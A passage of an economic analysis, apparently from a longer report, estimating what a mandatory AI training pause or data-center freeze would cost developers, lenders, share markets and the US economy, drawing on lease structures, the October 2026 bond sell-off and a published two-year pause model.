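| A quarter of staff | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion |
| All staff | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion |

A cost of about $1 billion to $6 billion a year is therefore plausible for Anthropic, though this range is an illustration based on accounting figures rather than an estimate from past pauses. A worldwide order would push the cost toward the lower end because rivals would have less use for the researchers. An order against Anthropic alone could push it above the range, because the key people probably hold more than an average share of the RSUs and a rival that was still training models could offer them whatever it thought the lost months were worth.

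The range would also be too low if staff measured their loss from the November share price. RSUs granted at April's price had nearly quadrupled in value by the first day of trading, so a 50% fall would cost their holders more than the whole grant was originally worth. But they would still have almost twice what Anthropic first promised them, and the company would have a stronger reason to compensate people who joined near the peak.

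Even the top of the range is less than a tenth of the roughly $70 billion that Anthropic owes under its purchase commitments and leases in the year to September 2027. The company could also pay in new shares instead of cash. At half the listing price, $5.6 billion of new shares would dilute existing shareholders by about 1% a year.

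## Who takes the loss if a developer cannot pay?

If a developer ran out of cash during a pause, its shareholders would lose first and its computing suppliers next. Lenders would lose whatever those suppliers, their owners and any guarantors could not cover. In many cases lenders might lose nothing, because a company as rich as Microsoft or Meta would bear losses before them.

Myers West told the Senate Banking Committee that OpenAI agreed to pay CoreWeave about $22 billion for data-center capacity (*Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*). If OpenAI stopped paying, CoreWeave would still owe rent on the buildings and repayments on the chips. If CoreWeave missed those payments, the building owners might be unable to pay their lenders. If OpenAI filed for bankruptcy in the US, it could reject the rest of the contract, leaving CoreWeave with a claim for damages probably worth only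 a fraction of the original sum.

Microsoft also rents computing capacity from CoreWeave. If Microsoft passed that capacity on to OpenAI and OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would lose the income but still owe CoreWeave the rent, and CoreWeave's lenders would lose nothing. This arrangement is common. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) observes in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, that AI developers in effect get their infrastructure through the hyperscalers' balance sheets and credit.

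### How a lease supports a loan

A builder's special-purpose vehicle usually signs a long lease with a tenant in order to borrow for a data center. Lenders mainly assess the tenant, because its rent will repay them. Each month the rent goes first to running costs, then to the senior lenders, then to the junior lenders, who charge more interest because they are paid later. The owners keep what remains.

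The loan is often non-recourse, so if the rent stops, lenders can take the site but generally can't pursue the builder's other property. The tenant also benefits, because the vehicle's debt does not appear on the tenant's balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that a site can therefore carry a lot of debt while the hyperscaler renting it reports very little.

Many deals add a guarantee. A rent guarantee covers payments the tenant misses. Broadcom, for example, promised to cover part of any shortfall on Anthropic's chip leases. A residual value guarantee covers a fall in the value of the site. If a tenant guaranteed a building's value at $8 billion and it was worth $6 billion when the tenant left, the tenant would owe $2 billion.

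These guarantees can leave lenders unprotected in a pause. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to provide guarantees for nine buildings in Ohio that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI, with total payments capped at $105 billion. According to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), each guarantee takes effect only when its building is complete and ready for service. Nvidia expects the first to take effect in the fiscal year that begins on January 31, 2028. If a broad freeze stopped construction in 2027, the buildings' lenders could not call on Nvidia's guarantees.

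Even for a finished building, Nvidia's main payment would come slowly. The tenant would have to default and then fail to fix the default in the time the lease allows, and Nvidia could then take time to check the claim. Perera also found a clause that lets a landlord sell a building and keep the right to Nvidia's payments. The new owner and its bank could then have a defaulting tenant and no guarantee, although no filing shows that any landlord has used the clause.

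Loans backed by chips have to be repaid faster than loans backed by buildings because chips lose value faster. Suppose a neocloud borrows $700 million to buy $1 billion of chips and repays $140 million a year for five years, while the chips lose 35% of their remaining value each year. After 18 months it owes $490 million on chips worth about $524 million, enough to cover the debt. If a pause interrupts its customers' payments after the first year and the neocloud makes no repayments for six months, it owes $560 million, $36 million more than the chips are worth, before any unpaid interest.

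For this reason, lenders usually want a contract from a reliable customer as well as the chips. Some avoid loans secured on chips altogether. Carlos Mendez, a co-founder of the investment firm Crayhill Capital, has repeatedly turned them down and compares them to financing a fax machine just before the invention of email, according to روزنر-أودين, موير and colleagues in *ثورة الذكاء الاصطناعي تحدث تحولاً عالمياً.. لكن تكلفتها باهظة*.

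### A $10 billion site loses its tenant

A hypothetical example shows the order in which investors take losses. A special-purpose vehicle owns a $10 billion data center, including its power equipment but not the tenant's chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimated costs, $10 billion would pay for roughly 770 megawatts. The owners put in $2 billion, junior lenders $1.5 billion and senior lenders $6.5 billion. Rent after running costs is $1 billion a year, and buyers value such sites at ten times their annual rent.

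The tenant fails during a pause, and the owners find another who pays 60% of the old rent, or $600 million a year. The site is then worth $6 billion if buyers still pay ten times the annual rent, or $4.8 billion if they have become more cautious and pay only eight times.

| | Invested | Recovered if the site sells for $6 billion | Recovered if it sells for $4.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior lenders | $6.5 billion | $6 billion | $4.8 billion |
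| Junior lenders | $1.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Owners | $2 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

Together the lenders lose a quarter of their $8 billion in the first case and 40% in the second. If the tenant had guaranteed a value of $8 billion and could pay what it owed, its $2 billion would cover all the lenders' losses in the first case, and only the owners would lose. But a tenant that left because it ran out of money is unlikely to have $2 billion.

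The lenders might do better not to sell. If senior debt costs 6% a year and junior debt 10%, the lower rent still covers the $540 million in annual interest. The vehicle would run short only if it also had to repay some of the loan each year. Repayments of, say, $250 million would leave it $190 million short. Lenders could postpone those repayments until rents recovered, which would make sense if they expected the pause to end soon. Waiting would be harder if the loan came due, because no new lender would advance $8 billion against a site worth $6 billion.

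An empty site is a more urgent problem, because six months without a tenant would leave $270 million of interest unpaid unless the vehicle had set money aside.

In April 2026, QTS sold $4.6 billion of bonds for a Georgia data center leased to Microsoft, and investors tried to buy three times that amount. Rosner-Uddin and colleagues report that many investors missed that the owner would have to find new tenants after the main lease ended. A pause could weaken demand for data centers just when an owner needed new tenants.

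### Who is exposed

The table compares some of the largest exposures. The amounts measure different things and partly overlap, so they should not be added up.

| Company or project | Exposure in 2026 | Whose payments or value it depends on | Sign of strain in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $72 billion of liabilities | Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and other customers | Bonds below 80 cents on the dollar |
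| Oracle projects | $38 billion for Texas and Wisconsin, $18 billion for New Mexico | Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI | Some debt at about 90 and 80 cents respectively |
| SoftBank | About $60 billion invested in OpenAI | The value of OpenAI's shares | Insuring $1 million of debt costs over $40,000 |
| Hyperion, a Meta-backed project | Probably about $27 billion of debt | Meta | Bonds just under 92 cents |
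| Seven largest AI companies | Over $800 billion of debt expected by year-end | Mostly their own businesses | Record cost of insuring Meta's debt |

CoreWeave's $72 billion covers 51 data centers, according to The Business Times. The company's borrowing was $35.6 billion at the end of June, and the $72 billion also includes obligations such as leases. For the third quarter, CoreWeave expected to pay $860 million to $940 million in net interest but earn only $200 million to $260 million in adjusted operating profit, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026). If it lost a customer that supplied a tenth of its $3.66 billion quarterly revenue, and its costs did not fall, that operating profit would disappear.

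CoreWeave's customers are financially safer than CoreWeave itself. Microsoft supplied about 67% of its revenue in 2025 and could easily keep paying during a pause. The $22 billion that OpenAI had promised by mid-2026 is at most about a sixth of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion in orders. A default by OpenAI would hurt CoreWeave, but it would lose more if a pause left Microsoft and Meta with spare machines and they let their contracts expire. CoreWeave's leases outlast most of its customer contracts.

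Oracle has a large software business, so its lenders do not depend only on OpenAI. But some of its Texas and Wisconsin debt has traded at 90 cents on the dollar or less, and some of the New Mexico debt at about 80 cents after delays in getting power permits. Lenders can also decline to take part. In December 2025, Oracle's main backer refused to finance a $10 billion site in Michigan over concerns about Oracle's debt and AI spending, according to Semafor's *Oracle stock falls over US data center funding troubles* (2025).

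SoftBank could lose money even if OpenAI paid every bill. It invested $500 million in OpenAI in 2024, $30 billion a year later and another $30 billion by October 1, 2026. To raise the money, it borrowed against its stake in the chip designer Arm, and in September it sold $11 billion of debt at interest rates of nearly 10%. A SoftBank executive said that debt had not risen as a share of the group's assets, because the assets had gained value too. That stable ratio would offer little protection if a pause reduced the value of those assets. If a company has $20 billion of debt and its assets fall from $100 billion to $70 billion, its debt rises from 20% to 29% of assets without any new borrowing.

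Hyperion depends mainly on Meta and its advertising income. Its lenders would be at much greater risk if the tenant were a developer with no other income. The $27 billion figure comes from IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres*, which describes a Meta-linked project without naming it. That project is almost certainly Hyperion, the Meta deal that Van Nieuwerburgh examines in detail.

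The largest technology companies have taken on much of the risk that lenders avoid. Apart from their debt, they may owe more than $3 trillion under leases, energy contracts and guarantees, according to a Federal Reserve estimate that Governor Michael Barr cited in a speech (quoted in Richter 2026, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*). This figure is the most they could owe rather than their likely loss, and it includes rent they would pay anyway for data centers they use.

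Until late 2025, these companies paid for nearly all their AI investment from past profits, so credit markets had little influence on construction, according to the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026). In 2026 five of them will probably invest more than $800 billion, exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time, Van Nieuwerburgh reports. They could still pay their rent during a pause, but they have less spare cash to rescue anyone else.

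### The bond sell-off of October 2026

In October 2026, investors sold the debt of many AI companies and data centers at once. CoreWeave's bonds fell below 80 cents on the dollar, a price typical of companies in distress, and Hyperion's fell to just under 92 cents. Mint links the fall to OpenAI's decision to delay its share listing until 2027 and to slower sales growth at Anthropic. Investors also worried about permit delays and a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion lower than the company had signalled.

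Bonds for two projects leased by Nvidia traded at about 92 and 94 cents on the dollar, while bonds for Project Excalibur, a Microsoft data center, fell below 88 cents. A strong tenant therefore helped bondholders but did not fully protect them.

Prices also depend on how long a bond has to run. A 20-year bond paying 6.5% a year would fall from 100 cents on the dollar to 92 if investors demanded about 7.25%. A five-year bond with the same payments would fall that far only if they demanded 8.5%. A price of 92 for Hyperion's bonds could therefore mean that investors wanted slightly more interest but hardly feared that Meta would stop paying.

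The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt is harder to explain that way. Insuring $1 million of it against default for five years cost about $115,000 a year in late October, compared with about $11,500 for Meta, based on figures in Ma (2026), *Here's the 'core economic flaw' in the AI bull case*. If investors expected to recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, CoreWeave's price implied a roughly 61% chance of default within five years, close to the "more than 60%" that The Business Times reported. If they expected to recover only 20 cents, it implied about 51%. Part of the price also pays the insurer for taking the risk, so investors probably thought default was less likely than these figures suggest.

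The yield on CoreWeave's 2032 bonds had eased to 14.5% by the end of October, but it rose above 16% on November 6. Four days later, the company reported that its revenue had risen 168% in a year and raised its forecast. Its 2031 notes traded at 82.25 cents on the dollar on November 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave’s Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load*. At that price, investors would earn about 15% a year if CoreWeave paid in full, so they still considered it risky.

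Asianet Newsable's *Why Is CRWV Stock Rising Overnight?* (2026) reported that one of CoreWeave's founders then bought $30 million of the company's bonds. This was a modest sign of confidence, given that the founders had sold $2.4 billion of shares during the year.

CoreWeave also said it would not issue more unsecured bonds at current yields and would rely more on advance payments from customers. In late November, *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that banks were preparing a loan of about $4 billion at 7% to 7.5%, supported by business with Meta. Borrowing at that rate would save about $300 million a year compared with the 15% that bondholders were demanding.

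If the new lenders have first claim on Meta's payments, the saving comes at the expense of unsecured bondholders, who will have less to recover if CoreWeave fails. Shareholders would come after both. A pause could speed up this shift toward secured lending, since worried lenders would ask for the safest contracts as security and leave existing bondholders with the rest.

The wider market stayed open, and investors still lent readily to the strongest companies. Five AI-related bond sales had raised $67 billion since October 29, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. The fall therefore had more to do with investors distinguishing between borrowers than with a general refusal to lend.

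The sell-off suggests how quickly lenders might respond to a pause. Doubts about future income had raised CoreWeave's cost of borrowing by about five percentage points since June, even though no major developer had stopped paying and no government had ordered a halt. A long training pause would raise similar doubts, and within days these would probably affect companies that depend on constant new borrowing. CoreWeave, for example, spent about $5.7 billion more than it took in during the second quarter.

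The episode is much weaker evidence about how far prices would fall in a pause, because several pieces of bad news arrived together and nobody can reliably say how much each contributed. None of it legally required machines to sit idle, and a delayed listing affects a developer's funding more than its customers. A pause might do more harm because it would directly stop a developer's growth, or less if the government announced an end date and lenders believed it.

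The November prices may also indicate how investors would react to a broad freeze. Investors were then worried that political opposition would delay or cancel sites in Ohio, Texas and Georgia. Goldman Sachs estimated that construction bans could affect 45% of planned American capacity. CoreWeave's bonds fell even though fewer new sites could have made its existing ones more valuable. That suggests investors cared more about its unfinished projects and need to borrow than about that possible gain, although they had plenty of other reasons to sell that week.

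### Who holds the debt

Losses on data-center debt often end up with people who have no direct connection to AI. Pension funds, insurers and university endowments provide most of the money in private credit, according to Social Europe, so a retired teacher could have a small part of a pension invested in a data center without knowing it.

Insurers are also exposed through their owners. Some private credit firms have bought insurance companies and can fill the insurers' portfolios with loans the firms made. If too many of those loans failed, the parent company might have to put more money into the insurer. If it could not, state guarantee funds, which other insurers pay into, might have to cover policyholders. These funds work well when one insurer fails, but poorly if many fail together because they hold the same kind of loan.

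Banks lend to some projects directly and to private credit funds. Suppose a fund owns the $1.5 billion junior loan from the example above, and paid for it with $1 billion from pension funds and $500 million borrowed from a bank. If the junior loan becomes worthless and the fund owns nothing else, the pension funds lose $1 billion and the bank loses $500 million. If the fund has enough other sound loans to repay the bank, the pension funds bear the whole loss.

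The protection works only if the other loans are sound. Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su traced the obligations among AI infrastructure companies in a November 2026 working paper. They found that loans to separate projects can depend on the same few customers, according to Market Business News' *AI data center study traces how a missed payment can spread*. A fund with loans to ten data centers is poorly diversified if OpenAI ultimately pays for eight of them.

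Banks have been trying to reduce their share of the risk. Rosner-Uddin and colleagues report that JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank SMBC have tested ways of passing data-center risk to outside investors through special-purpose vehicles. Lenders also package private loans into bonds with different levels of risk. Social Europe notes that little is known about who owns the middle-ranking bonds, which would lose money after the riskiest layer but before the safest. Regulators could require lenders to disclose who owns them, preferably before a pause begins.

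### The losses if the buildout continues

Lenders have advanced only a small part of what the industry expects to need. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American AI infrastructure will require $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year. He assumes that builders complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 and have begun spending on another 118 gigawatts to open later. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion in his model, roughly two thirds of it for computing equipment.

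To earn the expected return, the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. Starting from combined revenue of about $100 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic, that means growth of roughly 80% a year for six years. If a pause held revenue flat for one of those years, it would have to grow by about 106% a year in the other five to reach the same total on time. (The comparison exaggerates the difficulty because other companies also sell AI services.)

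Possible loan losses depend on how much of the $10.3 trillion is borrowed. Van Nieuwerburgh and Su model an expansion in which debt pays for nearly 60%. If the same share of the $10.3 trillion were borrowed, lenders would advance about $6.2 trillion by 2032. Borrowers would have repaid some of that by then, so it is an upper limit on lenders' losses.

Lenders would lose $2 trillion of that sum only if a third of it were never repaid. If loans covered 60% of every site's cost, values would have to fall by about 59% across the whole buildout. If the loans were concentrated in sites where they covered 80% of the cost, as in the $10 billion example, a fall of about 46% at those sites would be enough. Either fall would require many tenants to leave, rents to stay low for years and guarantors to fail. A six-month training pause would be very unlikely to cause all that by itself. A pause in 2027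 would also come before lenders had advanced most of the money.

Even without a pause, the research firm Gartner expects data-center owners to need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 but to receive no more than $3.6 trillion from spending on AI services. It estimates that more than $4 trillion in asset value could be at risk of write-downs through 2032, Mint reported. Much of that loss would fall on shareholders, not lenders.

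### Would the losses spread?

Lenders would face larger losses if one company's failure caused others. Van Nieuwerburgh and Su modelled a case in which AI turned out to be less productive than expected. When they removed the effect of missed payments passing between key companies, private losses fell by roughly 30%. These knock-on effects were serious, but most of the losses in the model came from the weak industry itself.

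Investors might also sell sound debt because they could not tell which borrowers were safe. Barr said complex financing makes it "hard to know where risk resides", which can make a sell-off worse. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that the opacity of special-purpose vehicles reminded him somewhat of the subprime mortgage crisis of 2007 to 2009. He did not claim distress was imminent, and he accepts in his paper that strong demand could support the whole buildout.

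There are also good reasons to expect the losses to be contained. A stress test described in Chicago Booth found that the investors who would lose first are mostly outside the regulated banking system. Losses in that test could reach $140 billion, and could go higher as borrowing grows. Van Nieuwerburgh and Su also found that owners have invested substantial sums, which would absorb losses before existing lenders do, although the expansion they model relies more on borrowing.

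In *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026), the economist Jason Furman thinks an AI bust would probably not become another 2008. He finds the widespread worry reassuring, because the worst financial crises begin with assets that people believe to be completely safe. Lenders did become more careful during the autumn, charging CoreWeave more and asking for better security. But their caution cannot undo loans they have already made, and it could leave weaker companies short of cash during a pause.

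*Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, also judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate. It appeared in January, before that year's heavy borrowing, so its conclusions deserve less weight than those of the later studies.

The losses are more likely to stay contained if the pause is short. Large companies could keep paying their rent, lenders could postpone repayments, and the owners of weaker projects would absorb much of the loss. CoreWeave's bondholders could still lose money without most banks getting into trouble. A pause of several years would be more dangerous, especially if it began after 2030, when lenders may have several trillion dollars at stake and many of the first leases will be ending.

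## How large would the damage to markets and the wider economy be?

A two-year worldwide pause would immediately cut the value of large American companies by 27.8%, according to what seems to be the only published model that prices an AI pause directly. Economists who have studied the nearest equivalent, a sudden end to the data-center boom, mostly expect a mild US recession or none. Both could be right, because shareholders would lose profits they had expected in the 2030s, while the wider economy would mainly lose current building work and some household spending.

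### A model of a two-year pause

Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, published the model in May 2026. He was worried about his own AI shares and wanted to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause.

In his scenario, governments conclude in late 2027 that AI is a little more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then restricts the most powerful data centers for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of the speed they otherwise would. Developers can still serve customers, who use more AI because computing becomes cheaper. After 2029, moderate regulation holds progress to half its unregulated rate. The scenario therefore resembles a long worldwide training pause followed by lasting restrictions.

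| Companies | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Frontier developers | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Other large companies | $35 trillion | 12% | 1% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 27.8% | 17.6% |

McCluskey labels the total as the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, but the total includes frontier developers such as OpenAI, which has not listed its shares. Without the developers, the immediate fall would be 26%.

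He assumes that investors would overreact at first, partly because some who had bought shares with borrowed money would have to sell. Companies outside AI then regain nearly all their losses within a year, which accounts for more than half of the market's recovery. Chip makers and developers regain very little.

### Why the length of the pause hardly matters

In the model, a one-year pause cuts share prices by 27.5% and a four-year pause by 29.6%. Other assumptions matter much more than the pause's length. A two-year pause cuts prices by 22.5% if AI is only one useful technology among several, and by 31.8% if it is the main source of economic growth. Changing the share of AI's value that depends on new training shifts the result by about as much. The fall is 18.9% with both assumptions at their lowest and 35.9% with both at their highest.

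The length of the pause matters so little because growth stays slow after it ends. AI revenue falls by 2% in 2028 instead of rising by 63%, and this first-year shock causes much of the damage. Revenue then grows by 33% in the second year of the pause and by 38% in the first year after it, compared with about 60% in both years without a pause. Extending the pause by a year therefore reduces growth in that year only slightly.

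Nearly all the lost revenue comes after the pause ends. The model's yearly figures add up to $543 trillion of lost AI revenue between 2028 and 2040, before discounting, and only $1.8 trillion of that falls in the two pause years. If revenue returned to its original growth rates in 2030, the later losses would be about 40% smaller.

A simpler calculation gives a very different result. If a pause delayed every future profit but did no other harm, and investors required a return of 10% a year, the loss would depend almost entirely on the length of the pause. A six-month delay would reduce a company's value by about 5%, a one-year delay by 9%, two years by 17% and four years by 32%.

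McCluskey's finding about the pause's length therefore depends on investors expecting lasting restrictions. A government could probably limit the fall in share prices more by convincing investors that it would lift the pause completely than by shortening it from two years to one. But it might not be able to promise that honestly, since it may have ordered the pause to find out whether lasting restrictions were necessary.

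### The growth investors would have to expect

In the model, economic growth without a pause rises to 30% a year by 2040, fast enough to double the economy in under three years. AI revenue reaches $200 trillion that year, well above today's total world output. McCluskey describes the 30% more as what markets would predict in 2028 than as his own forecast, though he thinks growth could go higher.

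How far a pause would lower share prices depends on what investors expect from AI, because prices can only lose value they already include. If investors expected AI to add one percentage point to growth, a pause could not erase the value of 30% growth from share prices.

Interest rates suggest that investors are still far from confident that growth will approach 30%. *AI tech rout prompts US investors to rush into value stocks* reports that the US government could borrow for ten years at about 5% in November 2026 (Randewich, Valetkevitch and Carew, 2026). Lenders who were confident of such growth would presumably demand a much higher rate. McCluskey expects rates of about 11% in 2029 without a pause and 7% with one. Investors would have to change their minds quickly in 2027, and McCluskey calls his expectation of this surprise his most controversial assumption.

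Share prices can include some of this growth even if most investors think it unlikely. In Krugman's *bubbel trubbel* (2026), a recorded conversation, Jason Furman pointed out that a fairly small chance of Anthropic "taking over everything" would justify its valuation. Suppose a developer would be worth $12 trillion if AI transformed the economy and $1 trillion if it did not. At a 10% chance of transformation, its shares would be worth $2.1 trillion. If a pause and the rules that followed reduced the chance to 5%, they would be worth $1.55 trillion, or 26% less.

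Share prices might also fall without a pause. McCluskey assumes that shares are not in a bubble when a pause is ordered. In the same conversation, the economist Jared Bernstein said they probably are, because the industry's revenue is a little under $300 billion a year and would have to reach $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its planned spending. If he is right, a pause would bring forward some losses that shareholders would have suffered anyway.

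The model's "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.5 trillion is best ignored, because the AI companies in the model are worth only $37 trillion before the pause and cannot lose more than that. The figure is 7.5 times the $111.9 trillion present value of the forgone revenue. Investors often value a company at several times one year's revenue, but this present value already covers every year to 2040, so multiplying it counts the later years again. The calculation also treats revenue as profit.

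The $20 trillion fall in the whole market is more plausible. If a fifth of the forgone revenue had been profit, shareholders would have lost about $22 trillion. The close match may be a coincidence, but it suggests the share-price results could still be right despite the error.

### What readers objected to

One reader thought McCluskey had confused the stock market with the economy. When AI shares fall, investors can buy other stocks, and capital and workers can eventually move to other industries.

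Events in November 2026 partly support this objection. Randewich and colleagues reported that during a steep fall in AI shares, the typical S&P 500 company was up almost 7% for the year, while the index was up only 2% because its largest AI companies had dropped so far. But investors were also moving into government bonds, so not all the money leaving AI shares went to other companies. The model partly accounts for a shift to other companies, because companies outside AI recover within a year.

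Another reader thought the analysis neglected layoffs. AI companies can justify their valuations only if their products replace a great deal of paid work. If a pause prevented this replacement, workers would keep some of the income that shareholders had expected to gain, and the $20 trillion figure would overstate the loss to society.

The loss to society would depend more on productivity. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that AI has so far had only small effects on US productivity and jobs. A pause would therefore do little to reduce today's output through lower productivity, but it could greatly reduce future output if later models would have been much more useful.

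McCluskey warns that his numbers rest on "fairly arbitrary assumptions", some of which will prove wrong. He also thinks a debate about a pause could affect AI shares long before any order, and he had begun selling some of his own. If many investors sold early, shares would fall by less than 27.8% on the day of the order, though the total loss might not be any smaller.

### How much growth comes from building

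AI-related investment probably accounted for half of the roughly 2% growth in the US economy over the past year, according to a Bloomberg Economics estimate in NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*. Barclays puts the share at a quarter, as reported in sofokleous10.gr's *What if the AI bubble bursts?* (2026).

Imports can explain part of such a gap. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. If a company spends $100 million on an American data center and $75 million of that pays for chips made in Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the $75 million of imports, so US GDP rises by only $25 million. An estimate of US losses that leaves out this subtraction can be several times too high.

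Furman thinks about 75% of data-center investment goes to imports, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Jonathan Millar of Barclays estimated that data-center building added about half a percentage point to growth after subtracting imported chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *經濟學家示警：AI基建一旦停擺 台廠恐怕血流成河*. Wells Fargo put the contribution at about a quarter of growth after allowing for imports, according to Marketplace's *Second quarter GDP growth is brought to you by the letters A* (2026).

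The estimates also cover different periods and kinds of spending. The table adds figures from the bank UBS, reported in The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027*, and from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

| Estimate by | Added to US growth | What it covers |
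|---|---|---|
| Slok | 1.3 percentage points | AI-related investment |
| Bloomberg Economics | About 1 point | AI-related investment over the past year |
| UBS | 0.75 points | AI infrastructure in the first half of 2026 |
| Furman | 0.6 to 0.7 points | The AI boom |
| Barclays | About 0.5 points | Data-center building after imports |

These figures measure the effect of *rising* investment. If companies kept building at the same rate as last year, the contribution to growth would disappear. If they stopped building, the loss would be larger, because the work already under way would also end. *AI崩盘终极推演*, by 董, describes a report by the research firm TS Lombard that American technology companies invest about $1 trillion a year in AI. If three quarters of that pays for imports, a complete stop would directly remove about $250 billion of American production, or 0.8% of GDP.

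Slok is more worried about the speed of a reversal. Asianet Newsable reported his estimate that AI investment is rising by about 0.85% of GDP each year. The figure was 0.5% at the peak of the housing boom and 0.15% in the telecom boom. He warned that a boom this fast could unwind at a similar pace "if AI demand disappoints". Investment would then subtract 0.85 points from growth instead of adding 0.85, a swing of 1.7 points. But if three quarters of the spending goes abroad, the swing in US output would be about 0.4 points.

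He also argues that AI takes capital, electricity and workers away from industries such as housing and car making, which already suffer from high interest rates. By that reasoning, these industries could make up some of the loss if data-center building stopped, although housing markets recover more slowly than construction crews can change jobs.

### What economists expect if building stopped

Furman thinks that even a 30% fall in share valuations together with a complete halt to data-center building would not cause a US recession, according to Sky News Arabia. His main reason is that so much of the equipment is imported. He also expects a modest effect on consumers. He found that households had not increased their spending much as share prices rose, so they would have less reason to cut back if prices fell.

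EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reported an estimate by Neil Shearing, an economist at the research firm Capital Economics, that a fall in AI investment could take 0.3 percentage points off US growth. His colleague Stephen Brown expects no recession as long as demand for AI services holds up, because companies would finish the data centers they had started.

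Other estimates show greater damage. In June 2026 Bloomberg Economics modelled a 20% fall in the S&P 500 combined with a pause in data-center building. In that scenario, US growth fell by 1.5 points in the first year and the economy shrank for two quarters, according to 凤凰网's *AI泡沫若破裂代价多大？* (2026). In TS Lombard's scenario of a bust in early 2028, share prices fall 30%, about 800,000 jobs disappear, and there is a mild recession, with US GDP about two points lower.

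In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman argues that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, followed by several years of high unemployment. He bases this on earlier bubbles rather than on a model of AI spending. Finance economists are split on whether the money invested in AI endangers the wider economy, as a panel in Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) showed.

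The largest disagreement is over how much people would cut their spending after losing money on shares. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, uses a standard estimate that people spend about two cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites a Banque de France study that puts the drop at 2.7 cents.

At those rates, McCluskey's $20 trillion fall would reduce spending by $400 billion to $540 billion, or 1.3% to 1.8% of US GDP. If building stopped as well, the direct loss of 0.8% would bring the total to between 2.1% and 2.6%. That would cancel about a year of growth and perhaps push the economy into a mild recession.

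This is a rough upper estimate for shares, because foreigners own some of them and, in the model, prices recover part of their loss. The effect would also build up slowly, as Oxford Economics estimates that households take about five quarters to adjust fully to a change in wealth, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026). But shares make up about 35% of American households' net wealth, compared with 26% at the height of the dot-com boom, so the same percentage fall in share prices would wipe out a larger part of that wealth than it did then.

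Two further risks could make a mild recession worse. Furman fears that companies would use the downturn to make AI-related layoffs permanent. The government may also have less room to respond than in 2008, because public debt has risen from about 35% of GDP to more than 100%. Loan losses would be limited at first. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh puts them at about $50 billion if the boom ended now, 聯合新聞網 reported.

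Taiwan and South Korea would suffer more than the US because they make so much of the equipment. In the Bloomberg scenario, Taiwan loses about 4% of its GDP in the first year and South Korea more than 2%. World output falls by about $1.6 trillion, or 1.3%.

### Why a pause differs from a slump in demand

Most of these estimates assume that customers buy less AI than investors had hoped, companies cancel their building plans, and chip orders fall. A mandatory pause would instead restrict supply while customers still wanted AI. UBS reported in October 2026 that demand for computing had exceeded capacity ahead of schedule.

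In a training pause, builders could still finish their data centers and use them to serve customers. Brown's condition for avoiding a recession would hold, at least until the machines no longer used for training had met customers' unmet demand. After that, companies would have less reason to start new sites, and the pause would start to resemble an ordinary slump.

In a broad freeze, demand would continue, but builders could not finish the sites. Brown lists restrictions on data-center development as a risk outside his main forecast. A company that loses confidence in AI normally completes projects that are nearly ready, whereas a freeze could stop work on all of them in the same week. Construction could therefore fall faster than Brown or Slok describes. The Bloomberg scenario is the closest of the economists' estimates to a freeze because it includes a pause in building, but in that scenario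 investors have also lost confidence in AI.

Recovery could be quicker after a freeze than after a bubble bursts. A burst bubble leaves owners with more capacity than customers want, and they may not build again for years. After a freeze, customers would be waiting for new data centers, and builders could return to half-finished sites if they had kept their workers and financing. Krugman's forecast of a slow recovery would therefore apply less well.

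This difference would matter little to chip makers while the freeze lasted. Even customers who wanted more chips could not install them, so factories in Taiwan and South Korea would lose most of the orders they would lose in a slump. More of those orders would return afterwards than after a slump.

Central banks could find a freeze harder to deal with than the Bloomberg scenario, in which inflation falls and the US Federal Reserve cuts interest rates three or four times. A freeze would also lower some prices, by reducing the data-center demand that has made memory chips and electricity more expensive. But it would make AI services scarcer, which could raise their prices. The Federal Reserve was already raising rates in the autumn of 2026 because of inflation, so it might cut them less than in the Bloomberg scenario.

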